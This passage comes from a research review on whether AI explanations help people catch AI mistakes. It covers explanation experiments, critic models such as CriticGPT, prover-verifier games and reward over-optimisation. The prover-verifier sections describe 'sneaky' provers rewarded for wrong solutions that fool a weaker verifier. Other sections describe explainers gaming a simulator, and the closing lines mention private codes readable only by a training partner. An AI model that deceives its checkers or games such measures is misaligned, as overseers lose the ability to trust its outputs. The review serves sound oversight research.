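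| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Weighted 78 to 22 | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77.3% | 65.0% |

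The one-sided explanation would score higher than the two-sided arguments under an unweighted reward, but lower if the claims ChatGPT got right and the claims it got wrong had equal total weight. Both differences behind this reversal were statistically significant. The order of the other conditions is less certain, because each had only 16 people and about 70 decisions on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People were also faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half with the passages.

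The two-sided arguments helped partly by exposing weak reasoning. Sometimes ChatGPT could not make a case for the wrong side and argued for the right answer in both arguments. At other times it invented a convincing fact for the wrong side. This is one reason that, when ChatGPT's verdict was right, people did worse with the two-sided arguments than with the one-sided explanation.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with a stronger baseline. They recruited about 100 people for each condition of three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations.

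On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words supporting its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, the explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

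The evidence about wrong advice comes from only a few cases. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 50 reviews in each set and 7 of the 20 law questions, so one or two unusual items could have affected the results considerably, no matter how many people answered them.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive format that showed arguments for two answers when the AI's confidence was low and for one when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then find the right answer. The format also gives people no warning when the AI is confident but wrong.

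### Newer experiments

Later results depend on what the explanation contains. Jain and colleagues had people check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Separate groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, and the main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. When the fact-checker was right, people shown search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted people. When it was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

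Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found no increase in over-reliance from explanations that quoted relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict.

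Other results are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so explanations did not measurably help people catch mistakes. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, where prose explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy, about 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction or a neutral explanation, compared with 23% when they saw an explanation in one of the two persuasive styles. This difference was not statistically significant.

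The best explanation can also change as people gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised checkers, quoted evidence no longer helped. Showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were working alone.

### Oversampling and class weights

Developers can give more weight to cases where the AI is wrong by oversampling them, which means repeating them in training. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, using each of those 100 nine times gives its mistakes the same total weight as its 900 correct answers. But repetition adds no new mistakes, so the explainer may learn peculiarities of those 100 cases.

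Oversampling has another side effect when people make the decisions, because they learn how often to expect errors. Psychologists have studied this in visual search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed fewer events but raised more false alarms as the events became more common.

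*How one block of trials influences the next* describes this largely as a shift in criterion, in which people need less evidence to report a target but don't necessarily get better at recognising one. It also found that the effects of one block of images persisted into the next. People who have just seen an AI fail on half its cases may therefore reject more of its answers than ordinary users would. A decision simulator trained on their choices would then overstate how well an explanation protects ordinary users.

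Class weights avoid this problem. Developers show people the AI's mistakes at their natural rate, then multiply the scores on those cases. If the AI is 90% accurate, each decision about a mistake must count nine times as much as a decision about a correct answer for the two groups to have equal total weight.

Equal weighting makes the score noisier, because the few decisions where the AI is wrong now determine half of it. With 1,000 independent decisions and the error-revealing explanation from the first table, the standard error of ordinary accuracy is about 1.2 points. For the equally weighted score, it is 2.5 points at the natural rate of mistakes, or 1.4 points if half the cases contain mistakes. But including that many mistakes teaches people to expect errors, so developers have to choose between this and a noisier score.

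Class weights can also have no effect. Because GRPO divides the differences in reward within each case by their standard deviation, multiplying all the rewards for a case by nine changes nothing. Developers using GRPO would have to apply the weight after this division or sample the AI's mistakes more often.

None of this shows the explainer which answers are wrong. If the explainer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, it can raise $r$ only by making recipients more suspicious of every answer, which lowers $a$. To improve both rates, the explanation has to point out something that differs between right and wrong answers, such as a receipt dated after the fire.

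### Planted errors

Developers can also insert mistakes into correct AI output. They then know where each mistake is and can create as many as they need. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such mistakes to test workers. A hospital, for example, could alter an AI's diagnosis and check whether a medical student reports the problem. A language model can generate the mistake itself if it is instructed to mislead the user convincingly.

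Hunter and colleagues warn that workers might act on the false advice before anyone intervenes, become anxious about being tricked, overcorrect by rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They recommend debriefing people after each drill and running drills in a separate training environment when a mistake could be dangerous.

Planted errors do not always make people more vigilant. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials to a screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening. In research cited by *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people detect rare targets later, but also increased false alarms.

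An explainer trained on planted errors may also learn to recognise signs of tampering. A person told to insert a mistake may change one number in an otherwise sound answer, whereas a model's own mistake may affect the whole argument. Developers therefore also need to test the explainer on errors that models make on their own.

### The cost of a missed mistake

A more direct method is to put the real costs into the utility function $U$. Suppose that rejecting a right answer costs 1 and accepting a wrong one costs $c$. The average cost per decision is

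$$p\,(1-a)+(1-p)(1-r)\,c$$

For the rates in the first table, the costs per 100 decisions are as follows.

| Cost of a missed mistake | Persuasive explanation | Error-revealing explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 2.25 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 50 |
| 9 | 76.5 | 49.5 | 90 |

People would do best to accept everything when the cost is below 2.25, and to use the error-revealing explanation when it is above 2.25. The persuasive explanation is never the single best option, because people could get the same rates by using the error-revealing explanation on a random third of cases and accepting the rest unread.

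Equal weighting implies that accepting a wrong answer from the AI is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, because right answers are nine times as common here. That ratio may be too high for film recommendations and too low for cancer diagnoses.

A high penalty for missed mistakes also makes false alarms worthwhile. In 100 decisions, people given the error-revealing explanation catch 6 of the 10 mistakes but also reject 13.5 right answers. If each rejection sends a case to a specialist, the utility should include the specialist's time. A very high penalty brings back the variance problem, since a few missed mistakes then dominate the score.

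Developers can give recipients the same incentives. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did, although the targets' frequency had a stronger effect than the reward.

### Models trained to point out mistakes

A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer. Its output is a kind of explanation meant to raise $r$, and its typical failure is reporting faults that do not exist.

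In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained critic models to imitate human criticisms of summaries, without any reward. In one test, writers produced misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers found that flaw 45% of the time with a critic's suggestions and 27% without them.

The writers judged 71% of assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. But with assistance, the number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

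For CriticGPT, OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and wrote a description of each one.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. They ranked several critiques of the altered code.
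4. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to score well on it.

This is an approval reward, but it is better informed than usual because the contractors knew about at least one real bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that contractors agreed less about which critique was better without a known bug to refer to.

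CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Reviewers who worked with it wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers alone and made fewer false reports than CriticGPT alone. The researchers could adjust how many problems CriticGPT listed, and longer lists included more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. They did not know which balance would most improve human judgements.

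They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

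Later critic models often get their reward from what another model does with their criticism. *RefCritic* (2025) includes this kind of feedback in its reward. Its two versions scored 68 and 77 on a test of locating errors in solutions. But their output grew during training, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for one and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the other. Output this long may be hard for a person to read, though a model can process it easily.

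A correct revised answer does not prove the criticism was true. A capable model may fix an answer after a vague complaint, or ignore a false one and keep its correct answer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

Models that check their own work also tend to approve too much of it. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model judged only 4% of its work wrong before reinforcement learning, when 29% was. After reinforcement learning with a reward for its critiques, it judged 21% wrong. It also caught 57.3% of faulty reasoning steps, compared with 31.6% after reinforcement learning without that reward. Another language model determined which steps were faulty.

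OpenAI has since deployed a code reviewer that developers use every day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want each comment to have a high value of

$$P_{\text{correct}}\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P_{\text{incorrect}}\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

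Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%.

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This only roughly measures how many comments were correct, because authors may ignore a real bug or make an unnecessary change. To catch more mistakes, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in the automated checks used to train code-writing models than in the reviewer.

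They also warn that teams may treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. If 10% of code changes contain a bug and the reviewer catches half of them without raising false alarms, about 5% of the changes that pass without comment still contain one.

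## Training solutions that a weaker verifier can check

Critics and code reviewers comment on work that another model has already finished. Developers can also train the model that does the work to write solutions whose mistakes are easy to find. Researchers call this model the prover and the recipient that judges its solutions the verifier.

The verifier only decides whether to accept a solution as correct. It is right if it accepts a correct solution or rejects a wrong one. Because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself, it can be much weaker than the prover, as a person would be when checking the work of a highly capable model. A solution is legible if a weaker verifier can easily tell whether it is correct.

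A prover's wrong solutions can be harder to reject than an AI's accidental mistakes, such as those of a fact-checking model. A prover rewarded for getting its solutions accepted can learn to write the kind of wrong solution that the verifier misses.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this problem into a game. They started from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trustworthy verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The theory has two standards for the verifier:

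- It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer really is yes.
- It is sound if no prover can ever convince it when the answer is no.

A verifier that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete.

In the game, the verifier earns reward for the right answer, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. Their interests agree when the answer is yes and conflict when it is no. Anil and colleagues prove that the game's equilibria give a complete and sound verifier if the verifier commits to its rule before seeing the question and the prover then responds to that rule. Other arrangements can settle into something useless:

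- If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because an informative message would help the verifier say no.
- If both commit at once, the verifier may ignore all messages, and the prover then has no reason to send useful ones.
- If the verifier sees the question first, its rule can simply be the right answer to that question, and it never learns to check anything.

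They tested the idea on simple tasks. In one, a 10 × 10 grid contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to determine its colour while looking at only part of the grid. The prover always argued for the same colour and learned to send coordinates. If the plus had that colour, the prover sent its location. If not, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch available, which the verifier learned to reject.

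High accuracy during training is not enough to show that this worked, because the verifier might be relying on an accidental pattern in the outputs of the prover it trained with. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the truth rejected none of them, because it had learned to accept whatever the prover claimed.

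### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. Their provers wrote full solutions to grade-school word problems with known numerical answers. The prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its original training. Training went in rounds:

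1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, learning to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on other problems, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
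3. The prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changes from one round to the next. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is less likely to work in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

For the theory, let $h$ and $s$ be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem $x$. The verifier gives a solution $z$ a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1, and $c(x,z)$ is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier maximises

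$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v(x,h),c(x,h))+\ell(v(x,s),c(x,s))\big]$$

and the prover maximises

$$R_P=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,h),c(x,h))+r(v(x,s),1-c(x,s))\big]$$

The penalty $\ell$ is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The reward $r$ is higher for any solution that fits the prover's role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it rises with the verifier's score.

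Kirchner and colleagues also change the definitions slightly. Completeness now requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept those solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject all wrong solutions from provers of the same family. They prove that both properties hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first and the prover makes its best response. If the verifier accepted a wrong solution, for example, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to it, so the game would not be at an equilibrium.

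The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models choose words partly at random and cannot represent every such rule. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero error, which is doubtful when it is much weaker than the prover. Even if an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it.

### Making the verifier check the mathematics

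The reward that worked best in practice differs from the one in the theory. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score across several solutions to the same problem. A solution with $V'$ above zero earns $V'$ if it fits the role and loses $V'$ if it doesn't. Every other solution earns −1. The scores below are invented.

| Solution | $V'$ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
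|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, fairly convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets no more reward than a wrong and unconvincing one. This breaks the theorem's condition that a solution that fits the role always gets more reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that came closer to meeting the condition, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart that way without checking the mathematics. In support of this, a very small model could distinguish the two kinds of solution throughout that training, whereas with the more successful reward they became hard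 to distinguish in later rounds.

With that reward, the sneaky mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from round 1, published by OpenAI, correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but gives 5 × 9 as 36. In a solution from round 3, the arithmetic is right, but Shawna's age is 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, which makes her father 75. To catch this mistake, a checker has to compare the solution with the problem.

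The researchers measured the verifier's progress by training new sneaky provers against it. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack after the initial round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. The main verifier, with a thousandth of the prover's computing power, still failed against some attacks until round 4.

Training was unstable and produced rambling, incorrect solutions when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. But they did not tune the training separately for each size, so poor settings could also explain these results.

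### Whether people can check the solutions too

The main human study had 75 paid judges decide whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. For each problem and version of the prover, the researchers showed at most one correct and one wrong solution. Each judge saw equal numbers of both, so accepting everything would have scored 50%. The researchers excluded four judges whose results were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

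In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), judges became slower and less accurate when the prover had trained only for correct answers. A summary of the paper reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Later in training, the prover solved each problem in several ways, and much of its writing became unintelligible even though its final answers were right.

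Over the rounds, judges became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, but no easier, and the helpful prover solved far more problems.

Part of the decline under correctness training may come from the choice of problems. The researchers used only problems on which a prover produced both correct and wrong solutions, and for a more accurate prover those are likely to be harder. This choice does not explain why judges did better with the helpful prover as it improved. Their improvement is good evidence that the benefits of training against a small verifier can carry over to people, and it is more encouraging for using models as stand-ins for people than the Reddit experiment with Qwen's decisions.

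The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten judges had a minute per solution and became less accurate over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. The main study found that people can spot the helpful prover's accidental mistakes, but it did not include sneaky solutions, so it did not measure how well people resist solutions written to deceive them.

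In the same pilot, some solutions came from a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, with no helpful or sneaky role. The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. Making the verifier harder to fool may therefore not be enough to make solutions easier for people to check.

### The legibility tax

A model's legibility tax is the accuracy it loses when its solutions have to be checkable as well as correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers. OpenAI describes the helpful prover's gain as half of the improvement available from correctness training, which implies that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

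Some of the tax may come from the experiment's setup. The prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to persuade the verifier, so it could not explore several approaches and then write up the one that worked. It also used the same weights for the helpful and sneaky roles, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped correctness training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow. The 20-point tax is therefore the result of one method, and other methods might produce a smaller one.

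### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea. They train a solver to give correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's working, and its reward depends on keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. A sneaky translator also receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

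They call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the translator could justify that answer with quite different reasoning.

The game needs a different definition of completeness. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, a prover that gets a hard problem wrong fails, even if all its correct solutions are easy to check. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solutions when they are correct. They prove a similar theorem about the game's equilibrium, where the translator also keeps the solver's answer.

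In tests of the method, the solver and translator used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier used Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, adapted from Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3% |

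The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is not very surprising, because the translator's prompt stated the solver's answer and told it to end with that answer. The 22.3% is also a weak baseline, because Kim and Lee changed several parts of the older method and stopped it at round 4. They acknowledge that the prover's lack of a separate space for reasoning may have caused much of its loss.

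The researchers did not test with people whether the translations were easier to check, but they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. In the one example they print, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The final translation gives 42, works out 126, and then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky version has the same two steps and ends with 126, so the missing addition would have helped a reader tell the two apart.

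The reward may also make wrong answers more convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier scores above average is penalised by that score, while one at or below average is penalised by 2. Kim and Lee standardised scores within groups of four translations, so no score can exceed about 1.7, and a convincing translation of a wrong answer is always penalised less than an unconvincing one. A verifier that recognises the mistake can still reject both, but the translator has no incentive to make the mistake easy to see.

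### How far soundness reaches

*Soundness* is a claim about every possible wrong solution, but an experiment can test only a few. Kirchner and colleagues call their own attacks far from complete. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that soundness has to hold against every prover, whereas a model's ability to convince the verifier is an average over a set of problems. If a verifier has resisted 8,000 steps of training by one kind of adversary, fooling it that way probably takes more than 8,000 steps, but another kind of adversary might need fewer.

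In theory, repeated questioning can make up for a fallible verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier challenges the prover for $T$ rounds. If each round lets a false claim through with probability $q$, the claim survives them all with probability at most $q^T$. With $q$ at 50%, five rounds would let through about 3% of false claims. But this calculation assumes that the rounds are independent. If the verifier lacks the scientific knowledge to spot an error, it may miss that error in every round. The paper warns that both completeness and soundness can fail when a language model verifies work near the limit of its competence.

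Another limit is that the labels depend only on the final number, so both games count a solution as correct even if it reached that number through two mistakes that cancelled out. Both games also need a known answer for every training problem, a requirement that debate and similar methods try to avoid. Grade-school mathematics suits this training unusually well, because the answers are easy to grade and a reader can check each step against the problem. Kirchner and colleagues point out that some judgements, such as recognising a face, are hard to justify in words.

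### Legibility on harder problems

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined reasoning from models that had not been trained to make it checkable. They collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, law-school admission questions and graduate-level science. They then gave two small models increasingly long portions of correct reasoning and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. They call the average success rate transfer utility.

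The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, which could easily be chance with only 12 models. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the most accurate models, at 70%, and came first on transfer utility, so high accuracy doesn't rule out reasoning that weaker models can use.

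The researchers also asked small models to judge whether reasoning was right or wrong. The results depended on the subject:

- In mathematics, the small models were better at judging reasoning from models with high transfer utility. Their warnings were more often justified, and they caught more of the errors.
- On law-school questions with planted errors, their warnings were more often justified, but they did not catch more errors.
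- In science, transfer utility made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the length of the reasoning.

This is probably because a small model can recheck a calculation but cannot work out a missing scientific fact from the text. Making every step explicit may therefore help much less in subjects where the checker lacks the knowledge. The study did not test human readers. It also compared existing models, so it cannot show that training for transfer utility would make errors easier to catch.

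Tests with planted errors also overstated how well models find natural ones. On mathematics, one small model scored 0.83 at finding errors planted in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, but only 0.47 at finding errors that GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. The score combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were justified. The natural errors came from problems that most of the 12 models got wrong, so they were probably also harder to spot.

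### Does correctness training make reasoning unreadable?

Sullivan and Koller (2026) directly tested the effect of training in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained three small models on grade-school problems, either by rewarding correct answers or by having them imitate written solutions. Other small models then received part of the reasoning, without the problem, and predicted the final answer.

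The readers guessed less accurately with the reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma than with the versions that had learned by imitation, even when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that reasoning drifts away from ordinary language when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters are too few to establish this, and Llama and Gemma still got only 23% and 12% of answers right after reward training.

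They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that a legibility tax is unavoidable, because a model can drift without becoming harder to check. Their measure of drift covers every difference from human writing, including how often the answer is wrong. Suppose that people make mistakes on 10% of problems, and a model writes exactly as they do except that it makes fewer mistakes. Its drift is 0.14 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 0.60 if it is wrong 0.01% of the time, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear, though all its solutions could still be perfectly readable. The theorem shows only that a model cannot be more accurate than people while copying their writing in every respect, including their errors.

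There is some evidence that training can improve both. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, then had a frozen 3-billion-parameter model continue from there. The larger model received 0.1 points for its own correct answer and 1 point if the smaller model finished correctly, plus a reward for the right format. The table shows the larger model's accuracy when working alone.

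| Test | Rewarded for its own answers | Also rewarded for the smaller model's success |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH 500 | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AMC 2023 competition | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 competition | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Accuracy rose on all four tests, including competition problems much harder than those in the prover-verifier experiments, so there was no sign of a legibility tax. However, the smaller model only had to continue the reasoning and never had to decide whether to reject it. The training also had no sneaky prover, so it did not test soundness. The larger model could earn the reward by stating the correct answer in the first 30% of its reasoning, where the smaller model would always see it. Lee and colleagues did not have people check the solutions.

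## Optimising against a fixed group of recipients and a fixed test

A decision-accuracy reward is harder to earn with polished but uninformative explanations than an approval reward, because the recipient has to get the answer right. But during training the score comes from particular recipients, or one simulator of them, answering one set of questions, so an explainer can learn methods that work only on those recipients and questions. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops tracking its goal once a system is optimised for it.

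### Why the top score is too good

Some of the effect arises without any trick. Suppose a simulator scores eight explanations of the same case and a developer keeps the one with the highest predicted accuracy. Suppose also that the explanations' true effects on accuracy have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality.

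1. The simulator's scores vary more than the true effects do, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.1$ points.
2. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen explanation scores about 10 points above average.
3. Half the variance in the scores is error, so on average half of that lead is luck. People's accuracy rises by about 5 points.

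In general, if quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$, error has standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws,

$$\text{promised}=m_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2},\qquad \text{delivered}=m_n\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}$$

Selection still helps here. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 explanations gives an apparent gain of 17.7 points but a real gain of 8.9. GRPO favours high scorers among its eight attempts at every update, rather than keeping only the best, so the same bias builds up over training.

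Choosing the explanation with the highest simulator score can make people less accurate if the simulator overrates some harmful explanations. Suppose 1% of explanations contain a phrase that raises the simulator's score by 30 points and lowers people's accuracy by 10. A set of eight explanations has only an 8% chance of containing the phrase, and choosing the top scorer still raises people's accuracy by about 4 points compared with picking at random. A set of 500 almost always contains it, and choosing the top scorer lowers their accuracy by about 6 points.

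*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a rise and fall of this kind for ordinary replies. The study used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model, the true gain is at most

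$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the permitted drift from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift cannot raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. With $p$ at 1, going from 20,000 comparisons to 40,000 adds about 3%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used preferences, so the exact law may not hold for decisions.

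### What HD-RL's simulator promised

Shu and colleagues' final experiment allows the same comparison with real people. Their simulator predicted 71.2% accuracy for the explanations optimised against it, but readers reached 63.7%. The table gives the simulator's error for each type of post, as predicted minus actual accuracy in percentage points.

| Explainer trained on | AI-written posts | Human-written posts | All posts |
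|---|---|---|---|
| People's decisions (HD-RL) | +8.7 | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| Qwen's decisions | −1.4 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| People's preferences | −4.7 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Its own accuracy | −5.0 | −7.6 | −6.3 |

The simulator overestimated only HD-RL, the explainer that had trained on its scores. It predicted that HD-RL would lead the other three explainers by 16 to 23 points, but the real lead was about 9.

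Shu and colleagues read the same data more favourably, writing that the simulator "closely tracks" people's responses, with an average error of 4.5 points across the eight combinations of explainer and type of post. That average is correct, but it doesn't show the direction of the errors, and six of the eight combinations involve explainers that weren't trained on the simulator. It supports using the simulator to identify an explainer that is much better than the others, but not accepting its forecast for HD-RL as accurate.

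The 7.5-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error on 3,779 decisions is about 0.8 points. A general decline in the readers' ability is also unlikely, because the simulator would then have overestimated the other explainers too.

Besides lucky errors, the simulator probably had to extrapolate. The volunteers' results before training imply that only about one in seven of their decisions on AI-written posts involved hints suggesting an AI. After training, 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations of such posts suggested one. The earlier estimate, based only on the direction of the hints, was 60% accuracy, close to the 60.7% that readers achieved. The simulator predicted 69.4%, so its prediction seems to have included an extra effect from the wording that did not occur.

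The trained explainer still improved on untrained Qwen by more than 12 points. But Shu and colleagues tested only the finished explainer on people, so nobody knows whether stopping training earlier would have worked as well or better.

### Private codes

An explainer can also develop signals that only its training partner understands. Researchers have repeatedly observed this in communication games, where a speaker describes a picture and a listener has to pick it out from others.

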